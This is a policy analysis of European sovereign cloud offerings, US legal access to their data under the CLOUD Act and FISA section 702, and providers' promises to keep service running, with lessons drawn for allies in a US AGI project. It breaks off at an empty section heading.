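| Component | Microsoft EU Data Boundary | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS | Bleu and Delos Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Microsoft | Amazon | Thales, with a minority stake for Google | European companies |
| Management duties | To Microsoft's ordinary companies | To a German company that Amazon can instruct | To a company that Thales controls | To companies under European owners |
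| Staffing | Microsoft staff worldwide, with limits on access | AWS employees in the EU, who are residents or citizens | S3NS | The local operators and their contractors |
| Physical infrastructure | Microsoft | An Amazon subsidiary in Germany | Separate data centres in France | Separate data centres in France and Germany |
| Software and updates | Microsoft writes and installs | Global AWS teams write; EU staff control the systems | Google writes; S3NS inspects and installs | Microsoft writes; the operator inspects and installs |
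| Power to say no | Little | Fair against unlawful disclosure, weak against closure | Strong against instructions, weak if updates stop | Strong against instructions, weak if updates stop |

Local ownership does not take a cloud entirely out of American reach. AWS points out that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, wherever its headquarters are. The point is fair, though AWS gains from making its rivals look equally exposed. Thales, Orange, Capgemini and SAP all do business in America, and Washington could put pressure on them there. They would have more room to resist than an Amazon subsidiary, because the American company that receives the order would not own the operator.

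### SecNumCloud and the problem of American code

France tests for much of this through SecNumCloud, a security certification that ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, runs for cloud services. Most of its requirements are ordinary security practice, such as controlling who enters the data centre, encrypting data and recording what administrators do. Version 3.2, published in 2022, added requirements on protection from non-European law.

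The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. These shareholders may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board. The limits exclude the AWS European Sovereign Cloud as it stands, even if Amazon appoints only Europeans to manage it. S3NS would lose its certification if Google's stake exceeded 24%.

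If a certified provider relies on a supplier that is from outside the EU, or controlled by a company that is, that supplier must have no technical means of accessing customers' data. The provider must also be able to keep its service running without that supplier, using its own skills or other suppliers. ANSSI thus permits a European operator to use American code on these two conditions.

Some of this is easy to check. Assessors can read the share register and the licence agreement to see whether Google has a hidden veto. They visit the data centres, question administrators, list every account and network connection, and hire testers to try to break in. ANSSI then decides on the certificate, which lasts up to three years, with further checks during that time. It is much harder to check what the operator would do if Google withdrew, because nobody has had to run a Google-sized cloud for years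 without Google. An assessor can still read the emergency plan and ask whether the engineers understand the software.

S3NS obtained the SecNumCloud certificate for its main service in December 2025. Bleu passed the first stage of the process in April 2025 and aimed to finish in the first half of 2026. ANSSI certifies named services, not whole companies, so customers need to check the agency's list for the exact product. Delos has no SecNumCloud certificate and does not need one to serve German authorities. It has worked with Germany's federal cybersecurity office on the office's own requirements. The office's general cloud security catalogue, C5, requires providers to disclose which jurisdictions they are subject to but does not cap foreign shareholdings.

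Certifying S3NS was bound to be controversial, because its cloud is built on Google's software and sovereignty can be taken to mean being able to do without the United States. Few European clouds would pass so strict a test. OVHcloud, France's largest home-grown provider, has held the certificate for a service built on software from VMware, an American company, and European data centres generally run on American chips. S3NS's dependence is greater, though, because it takes nearly all its services from Google, and no other company could step in to maintain them. A provider that loses one American component may be able to replace it with a competitor's, and its engineers know the rest of the system because they built it.

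So the certificate is good evidence that Google cannot log in to S3NS or give orders to its managers, but weaker evidence that S3NS could operate without Google.

An allied government could ask for much the same arrangement in an American AGI project. A company it controlled would run the model on the country's soil, keep American engineers out of the system and inspect each new version before use. The inspection would be weaker than it is for cloud software, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Testers would have to run the model and hope to trigger any behaviour its developer had trained it to show only rarely. The ally would also depend more on new versions. Old cloud storage software still stores files, but an ally left with last year's model while the project moved on to a far more capable one would lose most of what it had joined for.

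## US orders to hand over data

American authorities have two main ways to make a cloud company hand over data from Europe. A prosecutor can get a warrant, which the CLOUD Act of 2018 extends to data stored abroad. An intelligence agency can use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires no warrant. A foreign ministry has more reason to worry about section 702, because agencies use it to learn what foreigners know and intend, though Europeans argue mostly about the CLOUD Act.

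### How emails in Dublin led to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug-trafficking case. Microsoft handed over the account details it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which the judge had issued the warrant, did not apply outside the United States. Prosecutors answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from their offices in Redmond, so no search would take place in Ireland.

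Microsoft lost in the trial court but won on appeal in 2016, and the case reached the Supreme Court in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month, with Microsoft's support. Prosecutors got a new warrant under the Act, and the Court declared the old dispute moot.

### What a warrant can reach

The Act's core provision requires a provider to preserve or disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

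The Act applies to businesses that let people send messages, or that offer the public storage or computing over a network, so it covers email, file storage and rented servers. An American court must also have jurisdiction over the provider. It always does if the company is based in the United States, and it may if a foreign company does enough business there. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, counts foreign subsidiaries of American companies as covered, and even non-American companies with American customers, though a handful of such customers might not be enough to establish jurisdiction.

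Congress did not define control, so American judges borrow the test used in civil lawsuits to decide which documents a company must produce. Most ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some, including federal judges in New York, ask whether it has the practical ability to do so. A parent company will usually meet both tests for data held by a subsidiary it wholly owns. Prosecutors can then serve the warrant on the parent without needing jurisdiction over the subsidiary.

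In practice, prosecutors need a warrant to get the content of emails or files, and a judge must first find probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. The warrant must specify what investigators may take, so they cannot use it to collect a country's data in bulk. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, made this point to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She also said the crime must be serious, such as terrorism or child abuse, but the law sets no such threshold for American warrants.

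Other data is easier to get. Prosecutors can demand names, billing details and sign-in times with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve first. For records such as who wrote to whom, they need a court order, which requires less than probable cause.

A court can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the order. Since 2017 the Justice Department has advised prosecutors to ask an organisation for its data, rather than its cloud provider, unless this would harm the investigation. The advice is sensible, but customers cannot enforce it.

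### Contesting a warrant

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to file a special motion to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". If the judge agrees that disclosure would break that law, the judge weighs the needs of the investigation against the foreign state's interests, and also considers the likely penalties for the provider and the chance of getting the evidence some other way.

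A government qualifies only if it has signed an executive agreement with the United States and gives providers a comparable right in its own courts. Under these agreements, each side's investigators can order data directly from the other side's providers in serious criminal cases. The British agreement took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024. The EU has been negotiating since 2019 and Canada since 2022, but neither appears to have an agreement in force. Microsoft therefore cannot use the special motion to protect a French ministry. It could try to use the motion for a British ministry if it could name a British law that disclosure would break.

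Everyone else has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which courts give some weight to the laws of other countries. The Act left it in place, and de Bilbao cited it as one of Microsoft's protections. Past rulings suggest that the protection is weak. In 1987 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a French aircraft maker, that American courts could order the disclosure of evidence despite a French ban. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day for Chinese banks that refused to produce records, even though Chinese law restricted disclosure. A judge might give European law more weight, because the United States can usually get evidence from Europe by treaty. But comity leaves the decision to the judge, so no provider can promise a result.

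These cases bear on the main defence of the AWS structure, which is that its staff in Germany would refuse to break EU law. A US judge would probably treat their refusal as an argument about comity (respect for foreign law), and could reject it and fine Amazon every day until it handed over the data.

### Section 702: surveillance without a warrant

Section 702 dates from 2008. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, puts the number of people affected at hundreds of thousands a year. The procedure has four steps:

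1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certifications and the rules for choosing targets. It can approve them for up to a year.
3. The agencies choose the targets themselves, without asking the court about each one.
4. The government sends a directive to a provider, which must help and must keep the directive secret.

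The agency must reasonably believe that the target is a foreigner outside the United States, and must expect to obtain foreign intelligence, which by law includes information about the conduct of foreign affairs. It does not have to suspect the target of a crime. A trade negotiator in Paris or Berlin meets these conditions. In 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to keep surveillance proportionate and within a list of purposes, but one of those purposes is understanding the intentions of foreign governments, including allied ones.

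According to *FISA* (Grayer, 2026), the US government can compel email companies to hand over the messages of a particular address, and phone and internet companies to give access to the internet's main cables. In 2023, a federal oversight board also mentioned another "highly sensitive technique" but did not describe it.

A warrant under the Stored Communications Act covers data that already exists, but a directive can require a company to keep supplying new material for months. If an AI provider deletes each prompt as soon as the model has answered, a warrant served a week later would yield no prompts, while an agency with a directive already in place might have received every prompt as it came in.

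Section 702 would be a serious problem for an ally in an AGI project. A government that used the project's model to plan its defence budget would be writing down its intentions for a company that Washington can compel to hand them over. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, is also director of national intelligence, which makes him one of the two officials who authorise section 702 surveillance.

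Providers can challenge a directive before the secret court. Yahoo did so in 2007, under an earlier version of the law, and lost. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, a threat that became public only in 2014.

In April 2024 Congress widened the group of companies that must help with surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the definition. The law now also covers any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. AWS, Microsoft and Google were already covered, so the change matters more for the companies around them, such as an American company that leases out a data centre or a contractor who repairs its machines.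 The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition narrowly, but Congress did not write that promise into the law.

American agencies can also spy abroad without any company's help. Richard lists Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence, as the authority for this collection. Customers need good security to defend against it, whoever owns the cloud.

### After the expiry date

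Congress must renew Section 702 periodically, and the last renewal ran until April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that Congress first moved the deadline from 20 to 30 April. A later extension kept the law in force into June. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the section lapsed the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

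The surveillance continued because the secret court had approved another year of it in March, and the law allows an existing approval to remain in force until it expires. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. McDaniel explains that companies still have to hand over data until then.

In June, not everyone was sure that collection would continue after section 702 expired. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley's warning that lawsuits might interrupt it, and some phone companies had indicated in April that they might stop cooperating if the law expired. McDaniel found that people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail. In November, Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. A European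 buyer should therefore treat section 702 as fully in force.

The reforms under discussion would not help that buyer much. Congress is arguing about Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally, and critics mainly want to require a warrant before anyone searches for those messages. That rule would not protect foreigners abroad, who are the intended targets.

### European laws that forbid disclosure

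Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign order for personal data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. American prosecutors using such a treaty would send their request to the French authorities, who would obtain the data under French law. This can take many months, so prosecutors prefer to go straight to the provider.

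A CLOUD Act warrant is not based on an international agreement with the EU of the kind described in Article 48 of the GDPR. A provider may still disclose personal data if another part of the GDPR permits the transfer, but European regulators read those grounds narrowly. They have accepted, for example, that a provider may disclose data to protect somebody's life. A provider that breaks the transfer rules risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

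The EU and the United States also have a Data Privacy Framework, which allows personal data to be sent to American companies that promise to protect it. In September 2025 an EU court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. The framework covers ordinary business transfers and does not make American warrants recognised under European law.

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data, such as engineering drawings or a budget forecast. It requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from getting such data in breach of EU or member-state law.

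Article 32 is less strict than Article 48 in that a provider may comply without a treaty if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and if a court there can hear the provider's objections and take European interests into account. An American warrant might meet those conditions, but a section 702 directive is much less likely to, because no judge approves the individual target.

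A company that receives a US order conflicting with foreign law can ask the prosecutor to seek the data from the customer or through the treaty, and it can challenge the order in court. If it loses, it has to break one of the two laws, unless it has set up its service so that it cannot read the data.

### What the companies have said under oath

Microsoft has told the French parliament which government it expects to obey. On 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025), a Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that data that French schools and town halls entrust to Microsoft through UGAP, the state's central purchasing body, would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent.

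"No, I cannot guarantee it," Carniaux replied, in PPC Land's translation, adding that this had never happened. ActuIA quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". According to heise's *Not sovereign*, he explained that Microsoft checks every request and can refuse one that is formally unfounded, but it must comply with a valid one and must ask the American authorities for permission before telling the customer.

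The answer was predictable from the CLOUD Act, and Amazon and Google, if truthful, would have had to say much the same about their ordinary clouds. But the testimony went against Microsoft's commercial interest, which makes it more credible than most statements in this debate.

At the second hearing, in May 2026, representatives of all three companies testified under oath. De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never given foreign authorities the data of a French public-sector customer, and later said the same of European public administrations. She also said that Microsoft's contracts commit it to challenge every request in court, which is useful but means only that Microsoft will contest a request before complying with it.

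The companies' transparency reports support these denials up to a point:

- Microsoft: Carniaux told the Senate that the reports showed no European company affected in recent years.
- AWS: Arnaud David, its director of public affairs for France and the EU, said that no request had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.
- Google: Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud could give only a range of 0 to 500 for orders under the surveillance law, since American rules prevent the company from saying more.

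These statements are fairly strong evidence about criminal warrants, because a company can count its warrants and a false figure would cause a scandal. They are much weaker evidence about surveillance, because a range that starts at zero could mean no orders or hundreds, and a single directive can cover many targets. Geraud de Lescazes added that Google's staff in France had no more precise information.

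Latombe asked David whether the AWS figure included requests that federal agencies had ordered the company to keep secret. David said it covered requests of every kind, which is hard to reconcile with the reporting rules that Geraud de Lescazes described. David may well be right, but a public affairs director in Europe is unlikely to know about every classified order that AWS receives in Seattle.

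### Testing the three forms of sovereign cloud

Lawyers consulted by the Dutch and German governments agree that storing data in Europe does not protect it from US orders. In 2022 the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised the Dutch national cybersecurity centre that European entities can fall under the CLOUD Act even if they are outside the United States. In 2025 legal scholars at the University of Cologne told Germany's interior ministry that US access depends on who controls the data, not where it is stored, and that an American parent can be made to obtain data from a European subsidiary. These are opinions, and American judges may disagree. The entries in the table, which are based on the same reasoning about the three forms, are also judgements.

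| Form | Criminal warrant | Section 702 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Data boundary | Settled: the provider must produce data it controls | The provider is covered, and its American staff can reach the systems |
| Provider-owned sovereign cloud | The parent probably has control; the result depends on the keys and the staff; no court has ruled | The parent is covered; no public ruling on systems its American staff cannot enter |
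| Partner-operated cloud | The American supplier probably has nothing to produce; the local owner's exposure depends on its business in America | The supplier is covered but holds no data; no public ruling on whether it must help through its software |

Suppose a New York prosecutor investigating bribery gets a warrant for the files of an official at a European port authority. If the port uses Microsoft's ordinary cloud with the EU Data Boundary switched on, the case resembles the Dublin one, and Congress has settled such cases in the prosecutor's favour. Archived files that the port had encrypted with its own key would stay unreadable, but Richard reports ANSSI's warning that encryption is often inadequate in practice because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too.

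If the port uses the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, the warrant goes to Amazon in Seattle. Amazon owns the German companies and can instruct their managers, which suggests that it controls the data. But AWS says that nobody outside the EU has the technical means to read the files, and the German managers need not follow an unlawful instruction. A judge would probably find that Amazon has control and leave it to work out how to comply. If the port alone holds the keys and the files are not in use, Amazon cannot produce readable files. If AWS's systems can decrypt the files, employees in Brandenburg could in principle produce them, and the parties would then argue about comity.

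No court has ruled on a cloud separated this thoroughly from its parent company. It is also unclear whether a judge could order Amazon to write software that breaks its own protections. In 2016 the FBI got such an order against Apple, to unlock a dead gunman's phone, but dropped the case when it found another way in.

The Cologne opinion warns that a provider which deliberately locks itself out of its customers' data could face US penalties, because American procedure requires companies to preserve evidence they expect a court to need. This seems doubtful as a general rule, since companies openly sell encryption they cannot undo and no federal law requires cloud providers to keep a key to their customers' data.

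A US prosecutor would find it harder to get data from S3NS, because Google cannot log in to its systems. Geraud de Lescazes testified that Google has only an observer's seat there, without a vote or a veto. A warrant against Google would probably produce nothing. The prosecutor could try Thales instead, but would first have to persuade a judge that the court has jurisdiction over the French parent and not just its American units. The French state is Thales's largest shareholder and would surely object. Most prosecutors would then use the treaty.

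If an American agency wanted a negotiating paper that a foreign ministry official had given to Copilot on Microsoft's ordinary cloud, a directive could require Microsoft to hand over the paper, Copilot's summary of it and whatever the official asked next. Microsoft could object in the secret court, but the ministry would not know that there was a case.

The agency would have more difficulty with the AWS cloud, because it could hardly send a classified directive to engineers in Brandenburg, who have no American security clearance and would break European law by obeying. It would need to bypass them, most obviously through the software that AWS's global teams write. Section 702 requires providers to give all necessary assistance, but no public ruling settles whether that includes changing a product. The same question arises for Google's updates to S3NS, although French engineers inspect those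 before installing them. There is no public evidence that the US government has used either route.

Even section 702's reach over servers abroad is less certain than European reports usually suggest. Richard states that it covers data on foreign servers if the provider is based in the United States. Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor, took a similar view in a 2021 opinion for Germany's data protection authorities. They are probably right, but section 702 has no sentence like the CLOUD Act's on data outside the country, and the secret court has not disclosed any ruling on the point.

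### The American defence

On 23 November 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, sent American diplomats a cable telling them to defend the CLOUD Act, which he thinks foreign governments misunderstand and use as a pretext to exclude American companies. Satter reports in *Rubio weist US-Diplomaten zur Verteidigung von Datengesetz an* that the diplomats were to stress the Justice Department's oversight and the possibility of judicial review, and to reject any comparison with China. Hindustan Times quotes Rubio as writing that Chinese law makes companies hand over data "without any effective appeal rights or due process".

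Richard makes a good argument about criminal warrants. An independent judge has to approve each one, the provider can contest it in open court, and the Dublin case shows that a provider can win. The 2017 Chinese law he describes, by contrast, obliges citizens and companies to support the intelligence services.

Other democracies claim similar powers. De Bilbao reminded the French inquiry that the EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation lets an authority in one member state order a provider to produce data wherever it is stored. In 2025 a Canadian judge ordered the French company OVHcloud to give the police customer data held on servers in France and other countries. OVHcloud contested the order. European governments can hardly object to such orders in principle, because they rely on the same power themselves.

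*Two Visions of Digital Sovereignty* (Lawfare, 2023) argues that Europe should stop seeking immunity from foreign law. It says countries that respect the rule of law would do better to make it easier to share evidence, with agreed privacy protections. This is persuasive for ordinary crime, since police in Lyon chasing a ransomware gang may need emails from a server in Oregon.

French officials told Reuters they want a guarantee that nobody can seize data in European clouds except through a European legal framework. A French judge, rather than an American one, would then decide whether a warrant is justified. An ally can want this without believing that American judges are unfair.

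Rubio's defence does not apply to section 702. A court reviews the programme once a year, but no judge reviews the individual targets, who normally get no notice. The yearly review does provide some scrutiny, at least for Americans. IBTimes UK reports that in March 2026 the court objected to search tools that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the required approvals. The court still authorised another year of surveillance, and by late October the government had not published the ruling, weeks after the legal deadline for doing so.

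Europeans can complain to a special review court, but the Biden administration set it up by executive action in 2022, so a later president could abolish it without asking Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the federal board that oversees surveillance, which left it without a quorum.

The executive agreements are one useful precedent for an ally that wants better terms. The British agreement forbids American investigators to use it to target people in the United Kingdom, so the United States has accepted a written limit in exchange for something it wanted. The limit is narrow, because American prosecutors can still serve an ordinary warrant outside the agreement, and the agreement does not apply to surveillance under section 702.

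## Continuity of service: what providers promise

Continuity of service concerns deliberate shutdowns rather than accidents, which cloud companies handle well. They spread a service over several data centres with separate power and cooling, so that another can take over when one fails, and they usually credit customers' bills if the service is down for too long. Spare data centres don't help when somebody with authority over the provider orders the service shut off, because the order applies to all of them.

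Providers do not always distinguish technical faults from geopolitical disruption. Microsoft does on the web page about its European commitments, where it offers backup sites for the former and European partners for the latter. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, by AWS's chief technologist for sovereign cloud (Isik, 2026), puts resilience, survivability and independence under one heading, operational sovereignty, which could cover either a power cut or an order from the White House.

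On 20 October 2025, a group of AWS data centres in Virginia had a major outage. Forrester's *AWS Outage, Nexperia Seizure, And European Cloud Sovereignty Framework* explains that it hit many organisations outside the United States because they depended on systems in Virginia for tasks such as checking log-ins. The outage was accidental, but whoever controlled those systems could have cut off the same organisations on purpose.

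### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Microsoft's main continuity promise, made on 30 April 2025, is to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, "using all legal avenues available". It promised to write this into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, so that it would bind the American parent and every subsidiary. It also promised to store "back-up copies of our code in a secure repository in Switzerland", and to let European partners use that code if a court required Microsoft to suspend services.

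Microsoft added the contractual part in September 2025, as an appendix to its standard data protection addendum that government customers get automatically. As Microsoft describes it, the appendix improves on the original promise. It covers regional as well as national governments, and extends to the United Kingdom, the EFTA countries and candidates for EU membership. It also applies to an order to stop serving any of these customers, whereas the April wording could be read as covering only an order to close Microsoft's European operations. It does not list private companies or international bodies such as the International Criminal Court.

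Microsoft's readiness to sue is credible. It filed four lawsuits against the Obama administration and fought the Dublin email case to the Supreme Court. But unless a judge froze the order while the case ran, Microsoft would have to obey it or risk penalties, and it has not promised to disobey. American judges also tend to defer to the president on national security. A ministry could therefore lose its email the day the order was issued, even if Microsoft kept its promise.

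The European partners are supposed to cover that situation, but in April 2025 Microsoft tied their role to a suspension "required by a court". Sanctions and export-control directives come from government departments and can take effect before any court has reviewed them. On its current page, Microsoft offers the partners' help in one passage if any such order is issued, but another passage still refers to a court. A ministry should ask for the broader wording in its contract.

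It is also unclear what the partners could do. Local operators already run the machines at Bleu and Delos. Microsoft said in 2025 only that it would pursue similar arrangements for its ordinary cloud, which it plans to run from more than 200 European data centres by 2027. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), written by two Microsoft executives, reports a "resiliency partnership" with Delos and closer crisis planning among sovereign cloud operators. It does not mention the Swiss repository. A right to use the code would not give Delos the ordinary cloud's buildings or machines, which Microsoft controls, and a company set up to serve German authorities could hardly take over Microsoft's European cloud at short notice.

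### Clouds that can run alone

AWS relies more on engineering. In its contract addendum, AWS describes its European cloud as "designed to operate independently and indefinitely". It promises that, even without any connection to infrastructure outside the EU, customers will be able to retrieve their content, European staff will run the services and AWS will meet its security obligations. LeMagIT's *AWS EU Sovereign Cloud* calls this a strong commitment but says it is hard to know whether AWS can keep it. In the addendum, AWS also commits to challenging improper requests for data by all legally valid means, but makes no such commitment about orders to stop providing the service.

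Google and Oracle also offer separation from their main networks. Oracle says that its EU Sovereign Cloud has no backbone connection to its other cloud regions. Both companies sell air-gapped clouds, which have no connection to the internet or to the supplier, and Google says its version is built to stay disconnected permanently. These promises cover how a system works, so a customer that also wants the supplier to fight a suspension order needs a separate clause.

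A cloud that can survive disconnection, such as AWS's, is normally online and receives updates over the network. In an air-gapped cloud, staff have to bring in each update on a disk or through a tightly controlled transfer point. The air gap makes a remote shutdown much harder, but updates take longer to arrive and the customer usually has fewer services to choose from.

If the supplier's own employees run an air-gapped site, they may still have to obey their employer's instruction to close it. The customer is safer if it owns the machines and employs the operators itself. Microsoft also sells software for this arrangement, and Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say the software can run AI models with no outside connection.

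### Log-ins, addresses and certificates

Sebastian Vogelsang, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), asked what would prevent a remote kill switch, and whether the AWS software relied on licences, updates or control planes that someone outside the EU could revoke. A control plane is the part of a cloud that creates, changes and deletes resources. If it is in Virginia, programs already running in Frankfurt may keep running for a while after the link breaks, but nobody can start new ones or replace any that crash.

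AWS has tried to bring these functions into Europe. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that accounts on the European cloud are independent and do not work in other AWS regions. The cloud also has its own domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. The system's servers have names with only European endings, so the American company that runs .com could not disable those names.

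Amazon also set up a European root certificate authority to issue the cloud's trust certificates. This removes one foreign dependency, but a certificate still works only if the user's browser or operating system trusts the authority behind it. The main lists of trusted authorities belong to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, all American. A ministry could add the European authority to its own laptops by hand, but could not easily do that for every citizen's phone.

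AWS tested the design on 24 October 2026. *AWS* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the company's announcement, describes two systems that normally link the European cloud to the rest of AWS: the global backbone network, and a channel through which local staff send limited operational data abroad. Engineers switched off both for several hours and sent the backbone's traffic over the public internet. AWS says that customers' applications kept working and private connections to the cloud were unaffected.

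ETN's *AWS todisti*, a Finnish report, gives the same result, but it also relies on AWS, so the two reports amount to one piece of evidence. A live test is still stronger evidence than a design document, and AWS took some risk by running one while customers were using the service. The test shows that the European cloud can run without those two links for part of a day. But AWS chose the conditions, and the people at both ends wanted the service to survive. The test simulated a broken connection, which is an easier problem than an owner under orders to shut the cloud down.

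### Copies of the source code

Disconnected machines still need maintenance, which requires the source code, the version of a program that engineers can read and change. The traditional safeguard is code escrow. The supplier deposits its code with an independent third party, who releases it to the customer if a specified event happens, such as the supplier's bankruptcy.

The cloud companies' arrangements resemble escrow but give less independence. AWS keeps a replica of its code for authorised employees of its own European cloud, so no outsider holds it. Microsoft would give outside partners a right to its code, but its announcement did not name an independent custodian for the Swiss repository. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* notes that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not specify which code he meant. This matters because a partner that needed the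 software behind Azure would have little use for a copy of Windows.

Even with the right code, engineers need the supplier's build tools and tests to turn it into a working program. They may also need the supplier's signing keys, because many machines can't install software without the manufacturer's digital signature. The copy also has to be recent, because a two-year-old version would reopen every security hole the supplier had since closed.

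A careful customer would therefore ask the partner to rebuild part of the service from the deposited code once a year, on machines that the supplier does not control. It would also want the code to be released automatically, because if Microsoft has to approve the release after the order arrives, the order may forbid that approval. American export rules can apply to American software abroad, so a partner that already had the code might still face legal trouble for using it.

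### The first day, the first month and the first year

Suppose a national pensions agency runs on a provider-owned cloud like AWS's, and Washington orders the American parent to stop supplying it. The parent cuts every link, but the local staff keep the machines running. This is a generous assumption, because the parent could tell them to shut down the service instead. AWS's published test covers several hours of such a disconnection. The later stages below are estimates based on how clouds generally work.

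Pensioners would probably notice nothing on the first day, because the log-in system, address directory and certificates are local. The first failures would come from products the agency had bought elsewhere, such as an American service that texts log-in codes to its clerks, or a program that contacts a licence server in Texas whenever it starts. The agency could find these dependencies in advance by running its own disconnection test. If it used an ordinary cloud with a data boundary instead, service might end on the first day, because the parent company could disable the agency's accounts directly.

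During the first month, more licence checks would fail. Subscription software often keeps working for a few weeks without contacting the provider. Microsoft's desktop Office programs, for example, lose most of their functions if they cannot confirm the subscription for about 30 days.

The lack of security patches would be a more serious problem. When a supplier fixes a hole in software that it also uses elsewhere, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the hole, which the disconnected cloud would still have. European engineers with the source code could write their own fix, but they would first have to learn about the hole, and they could not reach the global teams that normally tell them. The agency might reasonably respond by taking some of its systems off the public internet, which would protect its records but also stop pensioners from checking their payments online.

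Over the first year, some hardware would fail. A typical data centre loses one or two percent of its hard disks a year and can replace them from its spares for some time. Parts the provider designs itself are harder to replace. The staff in Brandenburg could not order AWS's Nitro hardware from a competitor. They would have to strip parts from idle machines and turn away new customers, even as existing customers asked for more capacity.

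The software would also become outdated. New features would stop on the first day, which would matter little to an agency that pays the same pensions every month. But by the end of the year, outside suppliers might have stopped supporting the versions the agency was using. An AI model already installed on the cloud could keep answering questions, but the agency would not get newer versions of it.

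The pensions agency would therefore have to use the year to leave, and it might need longer because public-sector migrations are slow. So a promise of service "indefinitely" is less useful to a customer than a guaranteed number of months, backed by a stock of spare parts and a yearly test long enough to include a round of security patches. A government that hosted an AGI project's model on its own soil could ask for the same terms.

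### If the provider obeys the order

Contracts for these services generally let the provider comply with the law, and under AWS's standard terms that can mean ending the service. The June 2026 version of the AWS Customer Agreement allows the company to end a contract immediately on notice "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". The clause does not specify which country's law, and it covers requests that fall short of an order.

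Customers normally have 30 days after termination to retrieve their data, but they lose that right if AWS ends the contract under this clause. The sovereign cloud addendum does not restore the right, because its promise about retrieving data refers back to the same rules. A pensions agency should therefore keep a current copy of its records outside its provider's cloud.

The notice periods are weak too. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it closes the European cloud region, unless the law requires it to close sooner, in which case it will give as much notice as is practicable. It can also end an individual customer's agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. The addendum is part of standard terms that AWS can change by posting a new version online, so even the continuity promise appears open to revision. Large governments often negotiate their own contracts, and these clauses are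 good ones to negotiate first.

If the agency sued, AWS would have several defences. Both sides have agreed to comply with export controls and sanctions, expressly including those that apply to an American company. AWS is not liable for failures caused by embargoes or government orders, and it generally excludes liability for the service being unavailable. Any damages it does owe are capped at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. For most agencies, that cap would be far less than the cost of missing a pension payment.

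For customers in the EU, the exclusions and the cap do not protect AWS against claims for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Shutting down a pensions agency would be deliberate, but AWS would argue that the contract allowed it, and a court would probably agree. The agency could also ask a European court for an emergency order to keep the service running. It would have a better chance if it had negotiated the termination clause out of its contract, or limited it to European law.

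The new appendix strengthens the position of the Microsoft customers it covers, because Microsoft would breach their contracts if it obeyed an order to suspend service without contesting it. If Microsoft contested the order and lost, it would have kept its promise, and the customers would depend on the continuity partners. Microsoft goes further on data, promising compensation if it discloses a customer's data in violation of EU law. Its April 2025 announcement offered no equivalent for a suspended service.

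A compliance-with-law clause would weaken a promise of continued service even more in an AGI project led by Washington, because the US government could issue the order that released it from the promise. An ally would therefore need the agreement to name the powers that Washington will not use. Limiting the clause to laws in force at signing would not be enough, because those laws already give the president wide powers over exports.

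## US orders to cut off service

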